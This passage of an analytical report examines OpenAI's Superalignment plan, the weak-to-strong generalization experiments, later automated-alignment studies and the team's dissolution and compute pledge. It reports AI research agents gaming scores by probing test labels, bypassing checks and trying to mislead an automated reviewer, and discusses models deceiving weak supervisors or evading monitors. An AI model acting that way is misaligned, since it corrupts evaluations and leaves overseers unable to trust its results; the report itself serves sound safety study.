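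Filan mainly worried that an AI able to do alignment research would already be dangerous, because it would have to be smart, creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Leike answered that this depends on the order in which skills appear, which researchers can measure. They can compare a model's usefulness for alignment research with its ability to lie, persuade engineers or break out of its security. He also said the system does not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people or simple programs could link these together. Training it this way might make it less capable, but the team could accept that because the system would not have to compete with anyone's product.

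Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole problem, which is hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the work. Leike replied that people could put the larger goal into the model's instructions and reward each suggestion by whether it seemed better than their own ideas, without waiting years for the outcome. His answer shows that a useful assistant need not be a long-term planner, which is convincing for a system that does perhaps half the work. It is much less convincing at 99.9%, because thousands of small tasks linked together amount to a system that pursues a goal for months, even if no single part of it does.

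The 80,000 Hours host asked whether a model might learn to break out and cause great harm before it learned to help with alignment. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that the useful skills would come first, but he gave no evidence for this and said only that it needed to be measured.

Filan also asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve if people had already aligned something that smart. Leike replied that people would have aligned a system of roughly human ability on a narrow set of research tasks. A superintelligence, he said, would do every kind of task, faster than anyone could follow, and would need much stronger guarantees.

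A system that can do alignment research can presumably also make AI more capable, which would shorten the time left for alignment. Besides pointing to the delays between training runs, Leike replied that alignment had far fewer researchers, so it would gain more if automation helped both fields equally. This depends on what "equally" means. Suppose a company has 20 people working on alignment and 500 on capabilities. If it gives each group 10,000 AI researchers, the two become almost the same size. If AI multiplies each group's output by 100, alignment is still 25 times smaller. The outcome depends on how the company divides its compute, which is one reason the 20% pledge mattered to the plan.

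Leike's own division of the tasks also weakens his argument. If ordinary machine learning work is easier to automate than the vaguer questions specific to alignment, capabilities research speeds up first. He was right that not having his team wouldn't prevent this, since other companies were working on it too. That is a reason to have the team, but it doesn't show that alignment would catch up.

The most important objection is that people who can't solve alignment themselves may not be able to tell whether an AI has solved it. Leike replied that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one, managers can judge work they couldn't do themselves, and computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. He argued that the field would move faster if people only evaluated alignment research and left the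 rest to AI.

That modest claim is probably right, but it doesn't follow that people can evaluate alignment research well enough to trust a superintelligence with it. The computing examples involve checks that are certain, and alignment research has no such check. A buyer can also return a bad phone, and its maker hasn't studied which defects that buyer overlooks, whereas a deceptive model might have learned from its ratings which flaws people miss. Leike himself noted that scientists have sometimes got away with fake research for decades.

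Filan saw the same weakness in scalable oversight. If people train a critic by rewarding critiques they find convincing, they may get one that only sounds right, and then use it to train the next one. Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and said the team would test for it by training deceptive models and checking whether its methods caught them. Such tests are useful, but they cover only the kinds of deception researchers can think of and produce.

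Outside critics complained more generally that the plan postpones the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment as real and meaningful but could not see how the plan made the hard parts easier rather than harder. A later essay, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, argues that companies that hand alignment to slightly superhuman AI are admitting that they can't solve it themselves and are relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty. Leike had largely conceded the premise, telling AXRP that it was "somewhat crazy" to use AI to solve a problem that people were creating by building AI, but he still thought it was the best plan available. The difficulty is just as unknown for people working without AI's help, so the objection supports delaying superintelligence more than it supports choosing another research plan.

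Leike has since moved to Anthropic and doesn't claim that later progress has settled these questions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document that he and others commented on, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody had yet seen how existing systems would handle it.

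## What did the team find, and where does its research stand now?

In the Superalignment team's first paper, from December 2023, Collin Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to study the oversight of systems smarter than humans before any existed. They tested a scaled-down version of the problem, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. They trained the large model to do a task using the small one's answers, which were often wrong, and measured how well it did.

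### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and his colleagues trained a small model on the correct answers for half of a dataset. They had it answer the other half and trained a large model on those answers, which they called weak labels. To find out how well the large model could do the task at best, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

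A large model that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy its mistakes and score no better than the supervisor. The team hoped for more because the large model had already learned a lot from its pretraining text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which ability to use, and mostly correct labels might be enough for that.

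The team's measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

An image-recognition side experiment in the paper shows how performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A newer vision model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels, and 74.9% with correct labels. It gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so its PGR is 41.5%. A smaller vision model had a higher PGR, 57.8%, but reached only 60.7% accuracy because its ceiling with correct labels was lower. PGR therefore measures how much of a model's ability the supervisor can bring out, and is a poor measure of how able the model is.

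Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that only a superintelligence can do. Researchers can use it to compare methods now, but they couldn't use it to confirm that a method had worked on a real superintelligence.

The main experiments covered three areas. For the language tasks, the team turned 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, a step in RLHF, it had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred.

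Large models outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and size, though it isn't obvious why they should. The margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped | PGR with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
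| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through a chain of intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the ratings | Some 10 to 20 points higher |

The team's weakest result was in reward modelling, which matters most for alignment because OpenAI was using it to align ChatGPT. The team reached 30% to 40% there only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which it identified using the correct answers. It called this cheating, since a real supervisor would not have those answers. Burns and his colleagues concluded that RLHF without further improvements would probably work poorly on superhuman models, which supports the premise of Leike's plan.

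### How the confidence loss works

A large model that trains for long enough on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss counteracts this by rewarding the large model for trusting its own answer as well as the label:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target. The student's "own answer" is its current probability rounded to yes or no. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

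Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the large model gives it 10%. Plain training pulls the large model towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the target is a quarter of 70% plus three quarters of 0% (the large model's 10%, rounded to "no"), or 17.5%, so the large model can keep its prediction far below the supervisor's. This protects the large model's correct answers from bad labels, but it also preserves its mistakes.

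The method works best when the student is far more capable than the supervisor. For small students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also depends on half the correct answers in the datasets being "yes", which the team used to decide where to round. The team noted that the technique is practical only when there are few possible answers. That is not the case for research proposals or long programs, the outputs Leike most wanted to supervise.

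### What the paper implies for the plan

Leike's plan relied on each system aligning a slightly smarter successor, and the team tested a small version of this in chess. They placed two models of intermediate size between a tiny model and the largest one, and each model trained the next. The largest model did substantially better than when the tiny model trained it directly. The same method brought only small gains in preliminary experiments on language tasks, and none in reward modelling. Dividing a big step in model size helped in chess because small steps worked well there and big ones failed. In reward modelling, even small steps worked poorly.

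Another experiment tested the hope that a model trained on questions people can answer will stay reliable on harder ones. The team trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, then tested them on puzzles rated above 2000, a strong player's level. The training didn't improve the models' results on the harder puzzles and sometimes made them slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, so the chess result is a warning but doesn't settle the question.

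The team acknowledged two ways in which its set-up was easier than the real problem. One is that the large models in the experiment had no practice at predicting small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people say, because they train on what people write. A superhuman model trained on human ratings could therefore give the answers a person would give, mistakes included. In the experiment, larger models copied their supervisors' errors less, but that trend could easily reverse when the supervisors are people.

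The other difference is that the pretraining text includes examples of people doing many of these tasks, so the large model had probably already been trained on good performance. No text shows superhuman performance, which may make it harder to elicit. The image experiment partly addressed this concern, because the newer vision models were pretrained without category labels and still surpassed AlexNet.

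Another gap is that the team measured only how accurately a model predicts ratings. It did not test the predictions as a reward for further training, which tends to expose errors in them, and left that for future work. Burns and his colleagues also suggested having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models, to check whether results with human supervisors are similar.

### The grants and the last papers

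OpenAI launched its $10 million grant programme on the day it presented the paper, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI had also planned more than $2 million in prizes, but moved the money into the grants. Although the fund was large for a young academic field, it was small for its stated purpose, since it would have covered only five grants of the maximum size.

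Several projects that the team had begun were published in the two months after OpenAI dissolved it. In June 2024, Nat McAleese and others described critic models trained to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that weren't there, though less often when they worked with a person. This is good evidence that scalable oversight works for ordinary programming, where an expert with enough time can still check whether a critique is right.

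The same month, Leo Gao and others applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4. This is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each entry stands for. Their dictionary had 16 million entries but still missed a lot. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the dictionary's version, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

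In July Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others published work on prover-verifier games. They found that when they trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking its solutions. To fix this, they trained the model against a much smaller one that had to judge its solutions, and sometimes told the larger model to write convincing wrong ones. People then found the honest solutions easier to check. The first finding has remained more relevant than most of the team's work, because AI companies have since relied heavily on training that rewards correct answers.

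### Weak-to-strong training since 2023

The 2023 paper started a small research field. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) alone cites more than a dozen follow-ups, on subjects including image recognition, debate and mathematical theory.

Much of this work is about when to trust the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier that predicts whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. On a set of science questions, the classifier scored 92.1 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and 89.3 when its training questions came from a different dataset. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several supervisors whose training data differ from the cases they have to label, and tries to identify the reliable ones. Both papers refine the 2023 set-up but don't remove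 the differences that Burns and his colleagues listed.

The more serious criticism is that PGR measures a model's accuracy, while the danger comes from its aims. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that a strong model can pick up misalignment from a weak one, and describes the field as still at an early stage. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), another follow-up, warns that strong models may deceive weak supervisors. A student could behave well on every example its supervisor understands and badly on the rest, and still have a high average score if the bad cases were rare.

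The original results seem to hold up outside OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on small open models, using a task much like reward modelling. Their best PGR was 0.23, a little above what OpenAI had found with plain training. The check is not fully independent, because Leike and Kirchner were among the researchers, but it used different models and data.

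### AI agents as alignment researchers

That human attempt was meant to set a baseline for AI agents to beat. Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each agent devised methods, ran experiments and shared its findings and code with the others. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

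Part of that score probably comes from luck and overfitting. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time, so the test set effectively became part of their training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that on fresh problems the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter about twice the human result. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough.

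The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limits on submissions stopped this only when they were extremely tight. On the coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student.

A second Anthropic project moved from weak-to-strong training to studying actual misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to devise training methods for a small open model. They could see their scores on three to five tests but not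 on a further, hidden test. The best-scoring methods also reduced all ten failures on the hidden tests, and methods the researchers tried on models up to 4.7 times larger kept their gains.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It does show that trying many methods is now very cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

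Leike had expected choosing experiments to be the hardest part of alignment research to automate. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, which suggests that choosing is less of an obstacle than he thought. But Wen and colleagues had found that agents did much better when each began with a different broad direction, so the evidence is mixed. In both projects, people had already made the most important choice by deciding what to measure. The agents in Chen's project also kept close to published work. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach, in which the model learns from its own non-flattering answers.

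The agents also did not come close to eliminating every problem. Chen and colleagues tested parts of their system in runs on flattery, where the complete version closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

The experiment closest to Leike's chain had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit for the ten problems, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data. But the agents worked towards the same audit that produced the score, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also almost as capable as Opus 4.8, so the result is only weak evidence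 about whether a model could align a much more capable one.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 did the final review of suspicious attempts. The agents ran on the same model, so the reviewer might share their blind spots.

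### The four-year goal with seven months left

Under Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly finished by mid-2026. Something like it now exists for problems where results can be scored reliably, and it arrived about on time, though the published evidence comes from Anthropic. Researchers were also supposed to know by mid-2025 how to make such a system trustworthy, but nobody knows how to do that yet.

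In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explain why the second part is so much harder. They focus on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a good result on a safety test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world, or combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten safety checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If there is a 5% chance that all ten share a blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. AI researchers with the same training and the same data are likely to share blind spots, so their combined work could look overwhelmingly reassuring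 and be wrong, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress so far in training AI to do such tasks reliably. The two approaches they consider most promising, generalization and scalable oversight, are the ones the Superalignment team chose in 2023. They also argue that science usually corrects its mistakes through trial and error, which won't work if the first serious mistake is deploying a misaligned superintelligence. The best reply is that success on scored problems may help with unscored ones. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would let people supervise work that has no score. But their agents' methods carried over poorly to coding and not at all to the production model, so there is little evidence yet to support their hope.

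OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which weakens one of the field's existing safeguards. Kirchner's work on school mathematics gives one possible reason, since rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check.

OpenAI's goal required a solution that would convince the machine learning and safety community, and neither Leike nor Bowkis and colleagues think the central problems are solved. A chance above 5% of meeting the goal by 5 July 2027 is hard to defend. Most of that chance would come from automated researchers improving very quickly, but Chen and colleagues expect slower progress. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. The most dangerous failures, however, may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers would need many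 such runs to test a single fix.

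## Why was the team dissolved, and did it get the compute it was promised?

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, its dedicated team for the four-year goal, after ten months. Its two leaders resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and the company reassigned everyone else. Leike, one of the two, complained publicly that the team had struggled for compute, and six people who knew its work told Fortune that it never got close to the promised 20%. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the company never settled how fast it had to provide the compute.

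### The attempt to remove Altman

The team lost Sutskever, its most influential member, in a fight over who should run OpenAI. In November 2023, four months after the team's launch, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever voted for the dismissal and that the other directors chose him to tell Altman.

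In May 2026, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against Altman and OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He also confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He was therefore already considering it when the two men signed the May 2023 post on superintelligence, and when OpenAI put him in joint charge that July of the new team, which depended on Altman for its compute.

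The directors' complaint was mainly about honesty, not the speed of AI development. McCauley, a director who also voted to dismiss Altman, told the court that the board worried about his resistance to oversight, his lies and the concerns that senior managers had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" (The New Yorker, 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*).

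The staff rebelled, and Sutskever wrote on X that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal. He signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and said in court that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever and several other directors involved in the dismissal left the board.

Sutskever stayed on the payroll for almost six more months but never went back to work. Some reports said he was leading Superalignment remotely. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, in late November. In practice, Leike was running the team without him.

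### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever resigned first, in mid-May, and Leike published his reasons for leaving on Friday 17 May, though reports differ on the exact days they resigned. That day, Fortune (2024) quoted Sutskever's farewell message, in which he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

Leike was much less confident. He wrote in a series of posts on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and had found it harder and harder to do its research.

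The difference in tone is hard to interpret because of OpenAI's exit agreements. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they broke it. Those who refused to sign would also lose the equity. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, public criticism by anyone leaving OpenAI that month probably deserves more weight than public praise.

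Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They said this work should mostly be rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, with a "very tight feedback loop", strong security, and safety and capabilities developing together. They did not rebut his complaint about compute in the passages Kahn quotes.

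After Leike's announcement, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. According to Fortune, Bloomberg first reported the change on 17 May, describing it as folding the team into OpenAI's broader research.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness safety team, gave a later date when she testified at Musk's trial. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said managers told her at the end of 2024 that they were closing her team and would also disband Superalignment. Reports published in May 2024 are better evidence of the date than a memory from two years later. Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two closures.

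### Why OpenAI closed the team

The resignations explain when OpenAI closed the team, but not why it did so instead of finding new leaders. The team still had about 25 researchers and more than three years to go.

A likely reason for the team's dissolution is that Altman and Brockman, in their reply, favoured work on the next model over attempts to make much later ones safe. Superalignment was meant to work on the later ones. Leike had told 80,000 Hours that its job was to solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet", while other OpenAI staff would go on fixing the problems of ChatGPT. The dispute was about which future systems should get money and chips now. Altman and Brockman also stressed learning from real systems, but Leike is unlikely to have disagreed, because his team experimented on real models too.

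Altman's view seems to have lasted. In a remark reported by Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He promised only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The failed dismissal made the team easier to close. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, and five of them said that the shortage got worse after November. One source disagreed, saying that the team had been short of compute from the start. If that source is right, the quarrel between Sutskever and Altman can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI's growing product business becomes a more likely cause. Campbell's testimony supports this, as she had watched the company become less interested in research and more in products.

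Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the preceding months. That August, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated and described people as "individually giving up".

OpenAI's management most likely already preferred to dissolve the team, and its leaders' departure provided an occasion to do so. This is an inference from what Altman and Brockman wrote and from the refusals of compute, since nobody has published a document recording the decision. Sutskever, at least, had not changed his mind about the work. In court in 2026 he called it the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

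### What OpenAI had promised

In a July 2023 post, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, for use over the following four years. Chips that it bought later did not count. OpenAI also called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It was less careful in the post's introduction, where it announced the team and the 20% in one sentence, and a reader could easily conclude that the team would get all of that compute.

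Many people took the promise to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". This leaves out the words "to date", so the four years seem to describe when OpenAI would acquire the compute, and the promise becomes a fifth of everything it would own by 2027. The host at 80,000 Hours said in introducing his interview with Leike that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project.

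Leike corrected part of this in the same interview. He said that the figure included compute on order, and that OpenAI had set it aside for the problem and not necessarily for his team. His researchers might develop a method and hand it to another group that was good at running things at scale, which might then use much of the compute. A sceptical listener had asked whether 20% of a fixed amount would look small as OpenAI grew. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with what the company had spent on alignment before, and that it was "a lot more" than three times as much. He had also defended it on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire.

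He did not expect to use all the compute at once. He told 80,000 Hours that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and that the team would most clearly need compute once it had an automated researcher to run. His schedule put that in the final year. OpenAI could therefore have given the team fairly little in 2023 and still kept its promise, if it had planned to give much more later.

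Leike also thought a good plan would be enough to get more compute if the promised 20% ran out, but within ten months his team was failing to get far smaller amounts.

### What the team received

All six of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share in the regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment.

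The lack of compute limited the research, according to one source. The team completed the weak-to-strong paper but could not carry out its more ambitious ideas.

The same source said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. These would have produced very different budgets in 2024. If the source is right, the team could not have shown that OpenAI was behind on the pledge, because there was no agreed schedule.

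Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall two years later, in a New Yorker article dated 6 April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial, as Farrow and Marantz place it, concerns the better hardware and not the figure of 1% to 2%.

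Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it is the most damaging evidence in the dispute, because an executive who believed OpenAI was keeping its promise and saving most of the compute for later would have told him to wait.

The two investigations support each other less than it may seem, because some of the four people may also have been among Kahn's six. Most of the sources were anonymous, and most had been on the losing side of an internal argument. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and OpenAI has apparently never published its own figure for the team's compute, which would have been the easiest way to refute the accounts.

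Farrow and Marantz valued the full 20% pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars. At that price, 1% to 2% of the same compute would be worth $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million for each of 25 researchers. Most university laboratories would have been glad to have that much. But OpenAI had used the full pledge to persuade people to join and stay, and Leike told The New Yorker that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who turned down other jobs because of it had some reason to feel cheated. Mowshowitz, who had praised the commitment in 2023, now called it "massively broken".

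### What a fixed amount is worth in a growing company

A defender of OpenAI could say that a fifth of its July 2023 compute was bound to become a small share of a much larger total. OpenAI doesn't publish its capacity, but suppose, as an illustration, that it was 100 units in July 2023 and triples every year. Twenty units set aside permanently would be 20% of the total at first, 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

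The table applies the same growth to each schedule Kahn's source described. It also includes the promise as many readers understood it, as a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute.

| What OpenAI sets aside | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all its compute, however much it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
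| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI never promised the team a fifth of all its compute in 2024, so a smaller share that year would not by itself have broken the promise. But growth in OpenAI's total compute does not explain a share as low as the reported 1% to 2%. In this example, capacity would have grown about 2.6-fold by mid-May 2024, and the 20 units would still have been almost 8% of the total, about four times the high end of the team's reported share.

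Leike explained that chips on order counted as secured compute, which makes the gap wider. If OpenAI had 100 units in use in July 2023 and had already ordered the 200 it would add over the next year, the pledge would cover a fifth of 300 units, not of 100. A year later the set-aside would still be 20% of the total, because OpenAI would have secured all the chips in use before it made the pledge.

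Under the schedule of 5 units a year, the team's share in May 2024 would have been about 2%, roughly what The New Yorker reported. Under the schedule that left most of the compute for the fourth year, the team was getting more than it was due. On either schedule, OpenAI had not broken its promise when it closed the team. But it is hard to believe that the company intended either one, because nobody outside OpenAI could have guessed them from the announcement and, judging by Murati's reported remark, the people in charge were not following them either.

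Other complaints don't depend on the growth rate. Executives refused a request for extra chips when the team was far below any ordinary understanding of 20%. A percentage also doesn't measure the quality of the machines, and an old cluster may be too slow to train or run large models. Planning to spend most of the compute in the fourth year makes little sense if the company dissolves the team in the first. Other teams could have taken over the work, as Leike had said they might, but OpenAI would then need to show which ones did and how much compute they used.

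### How OpenAI restated the promise

In a letter of 22 July 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Their footnote cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article. But their question left out two limits in the pledge, which covered only compute secured by July 2023 and only work on superintelligence.

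Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise, which he described as 20% of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). A day later, in an X post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Altman wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

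| Who and when | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Leike, later in July 2023 | Compute held or on order | The same, by whichever team | Four years |
| Senators, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon, 31 July 2024, as reported by Bloomberg | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety-related research | Multiple years |
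| Altman, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Altman's version differs from what OpenAI had written the previous July, which was that the new work came "in addition to" its existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks. Under his wording, the compute for those efforts could count towards the 20%. A company that runs automated checks on hundreds of millions of conversations might reach a high percentage without doing any research on superintelligence. On the other hand, his 20% appears to be a share of all OpenAI's compute, and in a fast-growing company that is far more than a fifth of its 2023 supply. Altman may have written carelessly. Either way, OpenAI had replaced a promise that outsiders could in principle have checked with one whose terms were undefined.

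The reported testimony of Sutskever, McCauley and Campbell in Musk's lawsuit did not deal directly with the compute pledge. The closest exchange came when one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI took massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer doesn't help the case for the 20%, since Leike had thought that compute was essential to his part of the mission. The jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the team.

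The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge in its original form. In the same example, 20 units a year for four years is 80 units. If capacity has tripled every year, OpenAI could provide all 80 between December 2026 and July 2027 with a little over 2% of its compute. If the chips on order in 2023 tripled the base, it would take about 7%. Either would be a small share for a company that says it wants stronger safeguards before it trains its next models, and OpenAI may already be using that much for superintelligence alignment. Outsiders can't tell until it publishes the figures the senators asked for.

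## What did the team's end signal about the forecast?

OpenAI gave itself four years to prepare for superintelligence and closed the project after ten months. Its leaders may have stopped expecting superintelligence so soon, or they may have still expected it but been unwilling to spend as much on preparing for it.

At least four explanations fit the events of May 2024, and only one of them involves the date.

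| Explanation | What it implies about OpenAI's date | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI no longer expected superintelligence soon | Later than 2030 | Leaders and leavers talk of longer timelines, and the team's researchers move to ordinary AI work |
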